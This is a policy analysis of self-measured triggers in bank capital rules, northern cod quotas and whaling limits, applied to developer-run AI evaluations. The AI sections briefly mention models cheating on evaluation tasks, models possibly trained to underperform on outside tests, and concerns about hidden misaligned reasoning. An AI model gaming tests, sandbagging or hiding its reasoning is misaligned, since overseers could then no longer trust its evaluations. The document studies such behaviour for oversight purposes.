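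More than 300 banks failed between 2007 and mid-2011, costing the insurance fund almost $60 billion. Most US banks were still using risk weights based on those of 1988. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that every bank that went through the process for lack of capital and then failed caused a loss to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had never set off the trigger. The comparison excludes banks that recovered, some of which the process may have saved. Regulators also said the process encouraged banks to raise capital and made closures more orderly. But Congress had created the trigger to limit losses to the fund, and the losses were still very large.

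GAO blamed the indicator's built-in delay more than the risk weights. Problems with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appear before its capital falls, and by the time its capital ratio drops below the threshold, it may be too late to save the bank. Measures of loan quality and of liquidity, a bank's ability to meet payments as they come due, helped predict failures and did better at identifying the banks that failed without setting off the trigger. GAO recommended that regulators consider adding a trigger based on such measures, and 23 of the 29 specialists it surveyed wanted some change to the system.

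Relying on regulators' judgement had not worked well either. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a watch list, for over a year on average, and the law allowed regulators to act before capital ran low. Yet in many cases they took no enforcement action, or waited until the last days before the bank failed or set off the trigger. The auditors had found the same hesitation two decades earlier, when they first called for a tripwire.

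## What happens when the regulated party measures its own trigger?

Under Basel I, banks calculated their own capital ratios, but regulators set the risk weights. From the late 1990s, regulators allowed large banks to estimate much of the risk themselves. These banks knew their own loans and trades better than anyone, but lower estimates also let them hold less capital. Researchers who compared the estimates with actual losses, and with other banks' estimates for the same borrowers, found that many were too low, especially at banks that were short of capital. AI developers who test their own models have similar inside knowledge and a similar motive to underestimate risk, and outsiders have fewer ways to check their results.

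### Why regulators accepted banks' own models

The Basel Committee first allowed internal models in 1996, for market risk, which is the risk that price changes will reduce the value of a bank's trading portfolio. According to *Risk sensitivity and risk shifting in banking regulation* (Hinterschweiger, Neumann and Saporta, 2018), the committee wanted to write the methods of the most sophisticated banks into its rules. It required a measure called value at risk, which JP Morgan had introduced two years earlier. A bank's one-day value at risk at 99% confidence is the loss it should exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Banks had to hold capital of at least three times their ten-day value at risk.

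Basel II, published in 2004, extended the idea to loans, partly to discourage banks from choosing riskier borrowers, which Basel I had rewarded. Under the new approach, a bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates the probability that those in each grade will default within a year. The committee's formula turns that probability into a capital requirement, which should be high enough that the bank becomes insolvent only once in 1,000 years. In the advanced version, the bank also estimates how much it would lose on each default.

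Supervisors had to approve the models first. German banks had to show that they had used a model for at least three years, and then validate it annually (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021, *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*). But many banks had more than 100 models with thousands of parameters, so a supervisor couldn't easily tell an optimistic choice from an honest mistake.

### A test with 250 days of data

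To discourage low estimates, the committee added a back-test to the market-risk rules. Every quarter, a bank counts the days in the past year on which it lost more than its one-day value at risk. A year has about 250 trading days, so an accurate model should produce two or three of these "exceptions". The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) sorts the results into three zones. Up to four exceptions is green and has no consequences. Five to nine is yellow, and the multiplier normally rises from three to between 3.4 (for five exceptions) and 3.85 (for nine). Ten or more is red, and the multiplier rises to four.

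Suppose a bank's model really covers only 97% of days. If the days are independent, the number of exceptions X follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of a green result is:

P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(250, k) × 0.03^k × 0.97^(250−k), summed from k = 0 to 4

= 0.0005 + 0.0038 + 0.0147 + 0.0375 + 0.0717 ≈ 12.8%

The faulty model therefore passes about one year in eight. The same calculation gives the chances for other models.

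| Days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as claimed | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 97% model's loss estimate is about 19% below the correct 99% figure, and the capital requirement is too low by the same proportion. A stricter test would catch more of these models, but it would also flag accurate models more often. If the yellow zone started at four exceptions, an accurate model would have a 24% chance of falling outside the green zone, and the 97% model would still have a 5.7% chance of staying in it.

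More data would help. With four years of results and a threshold set on the same principle, the 97% model would pass less than 1% of the time. But by then the bank would have changed its portfolio and probably its model.

The test also has flaws that more data wouldn't fix. The capital requirement uses ten-day estimates, but the test checks one-day estimates because a bank's holdings change too much in ten days for a fair comparison. The test also assumes that one day's result doesn't affect the next, whereas losses often cluster in a crisis. *Panel Discussion*, a critique of the 1996 rules, objected to this assumption and to the vague consequences of failing.

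The committee acknowledged that no dividing line could catch most bad models without also catching many good ones. It still preferred a weak test to judgement alone, and in the yellow zone it put the burden of proof on the bank. This was a sensible choice, given American supervisors' poor record with discretion.

### How banks used their discretion

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, used these exceptions to test whether banks understated their trading risk when they were short of capital. They collected 497 quarterly observations from large American, European and Canadian institutions between 2002 and 2013. An accurate model should produce 0.63 exceptions a quarter, and these banks averaged 0.54. In the calm years from 2002 to 2006 they averaged only 0.09, so their estimates were, if anything, too cautious. From 2007 to 2009 they averaged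 1.52.

A bank's capital should not affect its number of exceptions. A riskier bank should report a higher value at risk, and its losses should still exceed that figure on one day in a hundred. Yet when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. Weak banks might have had worse models in the financial crisis, so Begley and colleagues also compared banks on either side of the line between green and yellow. Those just above the line had almost five times as many exceptions in the next quarter as those just below. Model quality is unlikely to change that sharply at the line, but incentives do, because a bank in yellow already faces much of the extra scrutiny and so has less to lose from another exception.

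For loans, Behn and colleagues used Germany's gradual introduction of Basel II. Of the 1,603 banks in their data, 45 applied to use their own models, and supervisors approved these one portfolio at a time. Two banks could therefore lend to the same firm in the same year and both estimate its probability of default, even though only one bank's estimate affected how much capital that bank had to hold. Estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5–17.5%.

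The estimates were also lower than actual default rates. If the banks had used the actual rates from 2008 to 2012, they would have needed €34.7 billion (76%) more capital for these loans. The recession raised defaults early in this period, but the estimates were still too low during the recovery. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on those still under the old rules, so they probably knew about the risk.

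Fraud doesn't seem to be the explanation. When supervisors approved a portfolio, banks did not significantly lower their default estimates for the loans already in it. But in 2010, they underestimated default rates by about one percentage point more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Honest errors could produce this gap. If a model wrongly rates some firms as safe, lending to them looks cheap, so the bank lends to more of them and the average error grows. Behn and colleagues compare the result to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when people use it as a target.

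Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, found a similar pattern in the United States. They studied 14,870 syndicated loans. Because several banks share each of these loans, they could compare up to 15 banks' estimates for the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower probabilities of default. The difference between a bank with little capital and one with plenty could reach one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan's risk-weighted value by 33%.

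Natural optimism probably doesn't explain why banks with little capital made lower risk estimates. The link between capital and estimates remained after Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, and it was concentrated in loans to private companies, where a bank has more room for judgement. The weaker banks' estimates also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged. If these banks had sincerely believed their lower estimates, their interest rates should have reflected them.

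Hinterschweiger and colleagues cite a US Senate inquiry into a $6.2 billion trading loss at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The inquiry found that a key motive for the bank's new value-at-risk model was to produce lower risk figures.

### How much of the disagreement was innocent?

In 2013 the Basel Committee published two studies in which banks estimated the risk of identical trading portfolios. For the main diversified portfolio, the most cautious bank's result was 2.3 times the least cautious bank's, even after adjusting for differences in supervisors' multipliers. The second study also found that banks disagreed more about complicated trades.

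Some of this disagreement would occur even if every bank were honest. Suppose many banks use the same unbiased method to estimate a default probability that is really 0.1%, and each has data on a different set of 10,000 loans. They should see ten defaults on average, but about 95% will see between 4 and 17, so their estimates will range from 0.04% to 0.17%, a fourfold difference caused entirely by chance. The problem is worst where defaults are rare, as with loans to governments and other banks, and a later committee study found more disagreement there.

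Another American study suggests that deliberate bias was not universal. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large banks and found that their default estimates differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. Comparing banks' estimates for an identical portfolio can't show whether they are gaming the rule. The stronger evidence for gaming comes from the studies that link low estimates to how much a bank would gain from them.

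### What the models improved

The German models that supervisors had approved were better at separating borrowers who later defaulted from those who didn't. A model can do this and still underestimate risk. If three firms have default probabilities of 1%, 2% and 4%, a model that gives them 0.5%, 1% and 2% ranks them perfectly but halves the risk of each. A bank can use such a model to decide which firm gets a loan, but a capital requirement depends on the actual probabilities. Quick AI tests have the same limitation when they rank models correctly but can't show at what point models become dangerous.

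Finer risk weights may also have given banks less reason to prefer risky mortgages. Hinterschweiger and colleagues studied British mortgages from 2005 to 2013 and found that in areas where banks with their own risk models did more of the lending, a larger share of mortgages were small relative to the value of the home. The financial crisis may explain some of this. Other research they cite found that riskier mortgages moved to smaller banks without such models.

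The evidence on predicting bank failures is mixed too, though it mostly concerns the older risk weights. Among about 100 large global banks, those that failed in the crisis had entered it with leverage ratios 1.2 percentage points lower on average than survivors' ratios, while their risk-weighted ratios were no different. But among 8,500 American banks, only the risk-weighted ratio distinguished failures from survivors. Most countries didn't regulate the leverage ratio before the crisis, but the United States did. Hinterschweiger and colleagues suggest that an indicator may lose some of its value once banks have to meet a requirement based on it.

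Basel III therefore kept internal models but added other constraints. One is a leverage ratio, which the United States already had. Another is a floor on the models' results, eventually set at 72.5% of what the standard weights would give. If the standard weights give a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, its own models can't bring the total below $72.5 billion.

The floor prevents extreme underestimates but allows smaller ones. A bank that should report $90 billion could report $76 billion, which is 16% too low, without reaching the floor. Behn and colleagues found an effect of about that size for a typical borrower. The Basel Committee also kept its back-test, which appears in its *MAR99 Application guidance* (2019).

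### How developer-run AI evaluations compare

An AI developer usually has more freedom than a bank. The Basel Committee chose the 99% standard, the 250 days and the boundaries of the zones, and banks made their modelling choices within those limits. Developers mostly write their own thresholds, choose the tests and decide what a borderline score means. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 companies' safety policies with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk is acceptable, and seven scored zero on internal audit. These scores measure written commitments, not what companies do, and Anthropic has since replaced its policy.

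Outside testers can take over some of the choices. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it used its own tasks and software and allowed the model 32 million tokens (small units of text) per attempt, more than it had ever allowed before. Performance improved only modestly after 5 million. OpenAI's own Codex software seemed to do worse than METR's, with an estimated time horizon of under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes.

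METR also chose how to score the results. Counting cheating as success would have raised the time horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and leaving out seven faulty tasks would have raised it to 3 hours 28 minutes. Neither change would have altered its conclusion that the risk was low. Scoring is simpler in a bank's back-test, because a loss either exceeds the estimate or doesn't. However, the Basel Committee worried that fee income could hide trading losses.

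But METR still depended on OpenAI for information it couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI assured METR that nobody had artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities, that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it had shared any known techniques that would drastically improve performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. It also needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish, whereas a bank supervisor doesn't need the bank's permission to reach an unwelcome conclusion. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the later report on GPT-5.6 Sol too.

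Anthropic has used its own models to make the ratings for its index of how far AI has automated the company's research. This makes it easy to measure often. But if the models consistently overrate or underrate AI's work, more ratings from the same models won't reveal the error. People outside the company would need to rate a sample of the same work to detect it.

Researchers also have much less data on AI evaluations than on banks. Germany's central bank collects information on every large loan each quarter, which allowed Behn and colleagues to compare different banks' estimates for the same firm. AI testing has no comparable register, and each developer mostly rates its own models, so nobody could measure any bias in developers' ratings in the same way.

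Developers' decisions so far don't suggest bias on the scale found in banks, but the safeguards they had to add were fairly cheap. Banks' estimates were least reliable when capital was scarce and reporting truthfully would have cost them the most. The comparable case in AI would be an evaluation result that forced a company to stop training its next model while its rivals continued.

### Which bank remedies could work for AI?

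Most of the checks that regulators use on banks have a possible AI counterpart.

| Check on banks | AI counterpart | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisors approve a model before the bank uses it | A regulator approves the test method before the developer sees the results | Methods change too fast to build up a three-year record |
| Several banks rate the same portfolio | Several teams test the same AI model | Outsiders need access to unreleased models |
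| A floor based on standard weights | A standard outside test sets minimum safeguards | Developers could train models to do badly on it |
| A leverage ratio | A second trigger based on something simple, such as training compute | It says little about any particular danger |
| A back-test against losses | A count of abilities that tests missed | There are few models, and often no outcomes to check |
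| A higher multiplier after many exceptions | A wider buffer for developers whose tests missed abilities | It needs a working back-test |

Having several teams test the same model is probably the best place to start, since it requires no data on disasters. If one team scores the model twice as high as another does, either their methods differ or one of them has elicited the model's abilities badly, and they can investigate which. But agreement between the teams wouldn't prove the tests are right, because they could all be making the same mistake.

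Back-testing is much harder for AI. An "exception" could be a model that a developer finds to be below a threshold and someone later shows was above it. Suppose a developer claims that at most 10% of its findings are wrong in this way, and releases ten models. A developer that is wrong 10% of the time would have three or more exceptions only 7% of the time, so three would be a reasonable point at which to investigate. But a developer that is wrong 30% of the time would still have two or fewer exceptions, and pass, 38% of the time. The bank's 97% model also fails three times as often as claimed, but it passes only 13% of the time because a year of trading provides 250 results rather than ten.

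Forecasts of AI capabilities can also be back-tested, but the outcome itself may be in dispute. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected that if past trends held, the time horizon of OpenAI's models would be at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. In June, two months after that date, METR published three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lowest, which counts cheating as failure, is consistent with the projection, but the other two are far above it. METR had also changed its tasks and corrected its calculations in the meantime. A fair back-test would have to fix the scoring rules in advance and run the old test alongside the new one.

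Hacking is a better candidate for back-testing than biological weapons. If a developer reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of system, others can keep testing the model on isolated machines and record any break-in as an exception. With biological weapons, a year without an attack would count as a perfect record whether the tests were good, the safeguards worked or nobody had tried.

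## How did overestimated stock assessments contribute to the northern cod collapse?

Canadian government scientists overestimated the northern cod stock for about a decade, even though they did not profit from the catch and so had less reason than a bank to bias their numbers. From 1977, boats took cod off Newfoundland and Labrador at least twice as fast as the scientists intended. The government closed the fishery in 1992, after the weight of spawning fish had fallen nearly 100-fold. The overestimates were only part of the cause. After the scientists corrected them in 1988–89, ministers still set quotas well above the target, and the sea was unusually cold.

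### Reconstructing a stock from its catches

Stock assessors cannot count the cod in the sea, so they work backwards from the catch. Samplers determine the ages of some of the fish caught each year, and assessors use this sample to work out how many fish of each age were caught in total. They then follow each year-class, meaning all the fish born in one year. Once a year-class has died out, they can add up the fish caught from it, allow for natural deaths, and work out how many there were at the start.

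They can't do this for fish that are still alive. Suppose boats caught 20 million fish from one year-class in each of the past three years, and none died naturally. Those catches are consistent with 140 million fish at the start of the first year and 100 million at the start of the third, but also with 240 million and 200 million. The higher estimate is 1.7 times the lower one for the first year and twice the lower one for the third. The method is therefore least reliable for the most recent year, which is the one managers need in order to set a quota.

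Assessors choose between the possible histories by tuning the model to an index, a separate measure of whether fish are becoming more or less common. They had two indices for northern cod. One came from government research ships, which had surveyed the area with trawl nets since the late 1970s, and the other came from commercial trawlers, which reported how much they caught for a given amount of fishing.

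In *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, Baird, Bishop and Murphy describe how they and other government assessors did the tuning from 1980 to 1987. They judged each possible history by three statistical criteria, including how closely it correlated with the index. The criteria nearly always favoured different histories, so the assessors had to use their judgement, and they weren't always consistent from year to year. The survey always indicated a smaller stock than the commercial catch rates did. The assessors usually chose a figure about midway between the two, although they had no reason to trust both equally.

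The cod assessors chose a figure midway between two differing estimates, so if only one estimate was biased, their figure kept half the bias. Anthropic, by contrast, took the more cautious course when its tests of Claude Opus 4 disagreed.

### The F0.1 target and a doubled estimate

Northern cod had already collapsed once, with catches falling from a peak of about 800,000 tons in 1968, mostly on foreign ships, to about 140,000 tons in 1978. Quotas introduced in the early 1970s were so high that the fleets couldn't catch enough fish to reach them. In 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles, cut the foreign share and adopted a more cautious target called F0.1.

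F stands for fishing mortality, the rate at which fishing kills fish. If nothing else killed them, a rate of F would remove a share of 1 − e^(−F) in a year. F0.1 is based on the yield per recruit, which is the average weight of catch that each young fish entering the fishery eventually provides. When fishing is light, a little more of it adds a lot to the yield. As fishing gets heavier, boats catch more fish before they have grown, so the gains shrink. F0.1 is the rate at which the curve is only a tenth as steep as it is at zero:

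slope at F0.1 = 0.1 × slope at F = 0

Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich explain in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that this rate was 0.20 for northern cod, which removes about 18% of the fishable stock a year. Until 1983 managers aimed lower, at 0.16, so that the stock could rebuild. But yield per recruit reflects only what happens to each young fish, not whether enough adults survive to produce more of them.

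A quota is the target share multiplied by the estimated stock, so the share that boats really take is:

true share = target share × (estimated stock ÷ true stock)

If the estimate is double the true figure, the true share is double the target. Suppose the stock is really 500,000 tons and assessors believe it is a million. They aim to take 20% and set a quota of 200,000 tons. Growth and new young fish add 20% of the stock's starting weight each year, so a quota of 100,000 tons would have kept the stock level. If nobody notices the decline and the quota stays at 200,000, this happens instead:

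| Year | True stock at start (tons) | Quota (tons) | True share taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 40% |
| 2 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 280,000 | 200,000 | 71% |
| 4 | 136,000 | 200,000 | More than the whole stock |

If the estimate had fallen with the stock, staying at double the true figure, the quota would also have fallen, and 256,000 tons would have remained at the start of year four. Overestimating the stock does far more damage when the estimate also misses the decline.

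The lower target of 0.16 provided a buffer of 20%, but the error was much larger. Harris (1990), who led a panel appointed by the fisheries minister, concluded in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended level. The panel estimated the rate at the time to be 0.45 or higher, enough to remove about 36% of the stock a year.

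### Why catch rates rose

Commercial catch rates are a convenient index of cod abundance because the boats collect the data anyway, but they are prone to miss a decline. In winter, the offshore trawlers fished where cod gathered to spawn. If half the fish disappear but the rest still gather densely, a trawler that can find them may fill its net almost as fast as before.

Catch rates can also rise because boats get better at fishing. If a stock shrinks by 40% while new engines and electronics double what a trawler can catch from the same density of fish, the trawler's catch rate rises by 20% (0.6 × 2 = 1.2). The catch rate for northern cod more than tripled between 1978 and 1985. Part of that rise reflected growth in the stock, which continued until about 1984. Baird and colleagues later attributed another part to a more efficient fleet, and the assessors dropped the years 1978 to 1982 from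 the index.

The rising catch rates also encouraged people to build more boats. In *Learning from History* (1996), the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council (FRCC), which advised the minister, describes how Atlantic Canada's fishing industry replaced old wooden trawlers with powerful new ones, despite repeated warnings that the existing fleet was big enough. The owners had large loans to repay, which made it harder to keep the fleets within their quotas. Meanwhile, people criticised the stock assessments as too pessimistic.

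Some trawler crews misreported catches or threw fish overboard, according to Harris, but even accurate logbooks would have shown a rising catch rate. The government made the estimate, but one of its two main indices came from the fleet that the quota was supposed to limit, and that index changed as the fleet changed.

### The warnings of 1986

Inshore fishers, who worked close to the coast with traps and nets, had been catching fewer cod and blamed the offshore trawlers. Hutchings and colleagues describe a 1986 internal paper by George Winters, who headed one of the fisheries department's research divisions in Newfoundland. Winters argued that assessors had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied too much on trawler catch rates. He also found that inshore catches tended to be lower when trawlers took a larger share of the stock offshore, whereas others had blamed the poor inshore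 season of 1985 on cold water.

Researchers at Memorial University of Newfoundland came to a similar view that year, in a review that an inshore fishers' association had funded. Department scientists dismissed the review as naive and, because of its funding, biased. But in November 1986 their own advisory committee largely agreed on the facts, acknowledging that past assessments had overestimated the stock and that catches at the F0.1 target should have been 30% to 70% lower than it had advised. The committee then described the uncertainty as no worse than for other cod stocks in the region, and repeated the growth figures from the assessment it had just questioned.

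The next assessment, in spring 1987, was again too optimistic, and this time the survey was a major reason. It had found few cod in 1984 and 1985 and then a great many in 1986. A stock can't grow that fast, so at least one of the results was wrong. The assessors suspected the two low years, because the water near the bottom had been unusually cold and the survey had also found fewer flatfish, even though boats hardly fished for them. So they gave the 1986 result a lot of weight and estimated the stock at about 1.5 million tons.

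Later analysis found that their suspicion was half right, because the 1984 and 1985 results were too low but the 1986 result was much too high. By 1990 the assessors thought the 1986 stock had been only about 60% of what they had estimated in 1987. With so few years of data, a single bad survey could change the whole assessment.

The Harris panel blamed short and unreliable data series, but also overconfidence. It thought scientists were so convinced the F0.1 strategy was working that they missed the warning in inshore fishers' growing scepticism. It also criticised the department's peer review and recommended including outside scientists. It acknowledged that the scientists had to survey a huge area and that longer data series weren't available. The panel was optimistic too, and in February 1990 it saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival.

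### From the correction to the closure

In autumn 1988 the assessors adopted a more objective method of tuning the model. The new method and another year of data showed that the stock was much smaller than they had thought. In early 1989 they calculated that the F0.1 target allowed a catch of only 125,000 tons that year, less than half the previous quota, but the 1989 quota was 235,000 tons.

From then on, overestimation can't explain why the quotas were so far above the target. Setting them that high wasn't reckless on the evidence available, since the assessment suggested that a catch of 235,000 tons would leave the stock at about the same size a year later. But it meant giving up on rebuilding the stock, and it left no margin for error if the new estimate was also too high.

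The advice for 1991 shows how a clear target can disappear before it reaches a minister. According to Hutchings and colleagues, the department's scientific committee listed three options:

| Option | Quota for 1991 (tons) |
|---|---|
| The F0.1 target | 100,000 |
| Halfway between the target and the current quota | 150,000 |
| Double the target fishing mortality | 170,000 |

It also advised that there was no need to cut fishing to the target in 1991. A second committee, which included industry and government representatives, therefore left out the 100,000-ton option and added one of 200,000 tons, roughly the existing quota. The minister chose 190,000 tons. By the scientists' figures, that quota meant a fishing mortality above 0.40, although the Harris panel had called for an immediate cut to 0.30 or less.

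Scientists and politicians share the blame for that quota. The minister made the final choice, but the scientists had told him he didn't need to meet the target, and the committee papers gave little information about how likely the stock was to grow or collapse under each option. Hutchings and colleagues blame a system that required government scientists to agree on one view before advising managers, which hid how much they disagreed.

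Northern cod is a poor example of a trigger regime that failed only because of bad measurement, because F0.1 was a target and the minister could set a quota above it. The quotas for 1989 and 1991 were both about 1.9 times what the target allowed. Even after the estimates improved, the planned catch exceeded the target by almost as much as it had because of the earlier errors. A binding rule would have cut the 1989 quota roughly in half, but it would have done little before 1988 because the estimate itself was wrong.

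### Catch rates, overfishing or cold water?

In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse of northern cod*, Shelton (2005) disputes how much reliance on commercial catch rates contributed to the collapse, although this reliance became one of its standard lessons. He re-estimated the stock using only the research surveys and compared the results with estimates that used both surveys and catch rates. The catch rates had contributed to overestimates in some years, but he found no evidence that the assessors' assumption about how catch rates relate to stock size was a significant factor in the collapse.

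The 1987 assessment supports part of Shelton's case, because the research survey was also misleading that year, so dropping the catch rates would not have fixed the assessment. But his finding doesn't show that the assessments as a whole were sound. Baird and colleagues also blamed short data series and a subjective way of tuning the model. Whichever cause mattered most, the resulting quota allowed too many fish to be caught.

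Evidence about the marine ecosystem poses a stronger challenge. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025) attributes the wider collapse of the region's marine life to extreme cold combined with overfishing. Capelin, the small fish that cod depend on for food, collapsed in 1991. In the department's current model, natural mortality among cod aged five and over was below 0.4 before the collapse and peaked at 2.5 around 1992–94. Without any fishing, a rate of 2.5 would kill about 92% of the fish in a year.

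If that is right, the stock would have shrunk drastically in the early 1990s even with modest quotas. But the figure is a model estimate. Assessors can't observe most cod deaths, so they infer natural deaths partly from fish that disappear without showing up in the catch records. Unreported catches can therefore be mistaken for natural deaths, which the current model is designed to account for.

Overfishing and bad conditions also made each other's effects worse. The cod born in 1983 and 1984 were among the smallest year-classes on record, and the stock was declining before natural mortality peaked. FRCC argues that because nature is unpredictable, managers should always keep fishing light. When several poor year-classes coincide with heavy fishing, too few adults remain to produce the next good one. The overestimates probably didn't cause the collapse alone, but they led to catches that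 removed much of the stock's buffer, which might have made the collapse less severe.

### Moving the limit in 2023

Canada now has something closer to a trigger for cod, called a limit reference point. This is the stock size below which a fish population is judged to suffer serious harm. A stock below the limit is in the "critical zone", where managers should keep fishing to a minimum. If the relevant law covers that stock, the government must also have a rebuilding plan. From 2010 the limit for northern cod was the average total weight of spawning fish in the 1980s. A parliamentary committee heard in May 2014 that the stock was at 18% of that limit, up from 2% a decade earlier (openparliament.ca, 2014).

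In October 2023 scientists at a review meeting replaced both the model and the limit. The new model goes back to 1954 instead of 1983 and also includes data on young cod and capelin. The new limit is 40% of the spawning weight that would support the largest sustainable catch, a common standard in Canada. With these changes, Fisheries and Oceans Canada estimated that the stock had been 1.16 times the limit in 2021, with a 29% chance that it was still below the limit.

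The stock was reclassified because the limit was lowered. In the 2024 assessment, Fisheries and Oceans Canada reported that estimates of the stock since 1983 were largely unchanged, but that the old limit had been roughly 40% higher than the new one. The 2024 stock was 1.2 times the new limit. It would have been about 0.86 times the old limit, and still classified as critical. That year the government ended the 32-year moratorium, with a commercial quota of about 19,000 tons.

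A lower limit isn't necessarily worse. The old limit came from a model that started in 1983, so it couldn't include the decades before the first collapse. The fishers' union FFAW-Unifor, which had asked for a change for several years, welcomed the new model in *Turning the Tide* (2023). In *New Science for Depleted Northern Cod Stock Highlights Importance of Evidence-based Management* (2023), the conservation group Oceans North also supported updating the model with new data.

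But a department scientist who worked on the new model had recommended keeping the old kind of limit. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, would have set it at the stock size where the number of young fish is half the predicted maximum. He objected mainly that the limit the meeting chose depends heavily on assumptions about natural deaths, growth and fishing methods, all of which have changed since 1954. Across three versions of the model, the chosen kind of limit varied by about 260,000 tons, while his varied by 48,000.

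That is a strong argument for his version, since a range of 260,000 tons is about as large as the limit itself in the 2025 assessment. He conceded that his limit ignores some kinds of harm and that its 50% is just as subjective as the other limit's 40%. Canadian policy doesn't define "serious harm", so the scientists were also arguing about what the limit should protect, which more data won't settle.

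AI developers revise their thresholds too, as Anthropic did in April and May 2026. A developer or regulator who changes a threshold could report results against both versions for a few years. Outsiders could then tell whether a model's status changed because of its abilities or the new wording.

### Rising status, shifting estimates

In 2025 the department estimated the spawning stock at 524,000 tons, or 2.0 times the limit (95% interval 1.2 to 3.3). It put the chance that the stock was still critical at less than 1%. It projected that the stock was more likely to shrink than grow by 2028, even with no fishing. The government then doubled the total permitted catch to 42,867 tons.

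Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the stock at 2.3 times the limit, with an interval from 1.4 to 3.7. It gives a 70% chance that the stock is in the "healthy zone", whose lower edge the department hadn't yet defined in 2025. But the assessors had also revised their estimates for earlier years:

| Year | Spawning stock in the 2025 assessment (tons) | Spawning stock in the 2026 assessment (tons) |
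|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 541,000 | 284,000 |
| 2023 | 496,000 | 291,000 |
| 2024 | 444,000 | 338,000 |
| 2025 | 524,000 | 449,000 |
| 2026 | – | 542,000 |

If the new figures are right, the 2025 assessment had overestimated the 2022 stock by about 90%. The two 95% intervals for that year don't overlap, so the earlier one greatly understated the uncertainty. The assessors had also misjudged the direction of the error, reporting in 2025 that their model tended to underestimate the stock.

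Most of the revision probably came from leaving out the tagging data collected since 2020. Scientists release tagged cod, and fishers send back the tags from those they catch. Tag returns should rise with catches, but they hadn't risen with recent ones. This could mean the stock is larger than the surveys indicate, or just that fewer people send in their tags. The assessors don't yet know which, and describe dropping the data as an interim measure. As in the 1980s, two sources of data disagreed, but this time the assessors removed the more optimistic one instead of choosing an estimate between the two.

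The stock's status improved anyway, partly because the limit fell again. Dividing each year's estimate by its ratio to the limit gives a limit of about 259,000 tons in 2025 and 238,000 in 2026. The headline estimate rose 3% between the two assessments, while its ratio to the limit rose 13%. The department acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more with each assessment than the change in biomass justifies.

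In June 2026 the government raised the commercial quota from 38,000 to 59,000 tons. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026) defends the decision as sustainable and based on peer-reviewed science, with a total harvest rate of 12%. The fishers' union FFAW-Unifor had welcomed the assessment behind it in *Northern Cod Assessment Shows Stock in Healthy Zone* (2026). The conservation group Oceana Canada objected in *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) that the department was overstating the recovery by shifting its benchmarks, and put total removals at more than 65,000 tons. Oceans North (2026) had advised keeping removals at 42,867 tons until the stock had grown for longer, partly because of uncertainty about the model.

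The department's projections give some support to both sides. If boats take about 64,000 tons a year, the stock has a 60% chance of being in the healthy zone in 2029 and a 5% chance of being critical, but a 44% chance of being smaller than it is now. These probabilities assume the starting estimate is roughly right. If the 2026 figure were as far off as the 2025 assessment's figure for 2022, the true harvest rate would be about 23% instead of 12%.

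## Why did the whaling catch rule of 1974 fail, and what replaced it?

Canadian ministers could set cod quotas above the scientists' target. In 1974 the International Whaling Commission (IWC), the body of governments that regulates whaling, adopted a stricter rule that banned commercial whaling on any stock that had fallen too far below a set size. It protected plainly depleted stocks, but for the others it needed quantities that scientists couldn't estimate well enough. In 1982 the IWC voted to stop commercial whaling altogether. Its scientists then designed a replacement rule that needed less data and allowed smaller catches when the data were poor. The IWC accepted this rule but has never used it to set a commercial catch limit.

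### Three classes of whale stock

Until 1972 the Commission limited Antarctic whaling in "blue whale units". One blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. The unit system capped the total catch but not the catch of each species, so the Commission replaced it with a separate limit for each species. Also in 1972, a United Nations conference in Stockholm called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Gambell (1993), in *International Management of Whales and Whaling*, describes the 1974 rule, the New Management Procedure, as partly a reaction to that call.

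The rule relied on maximum sustainable yield (MSY), the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year. In an unhunted stock, births and deaths roughly balance. When whalers reduce the stock, the survivors probably find more food, grow faster and breed younger, which creates a surplus that whalers can take. This surplus is largest at the MSY level, when the stock is around 50–60% of its original size.

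| Class | Estimated size | Commercial catch limit |
|---|---|---|
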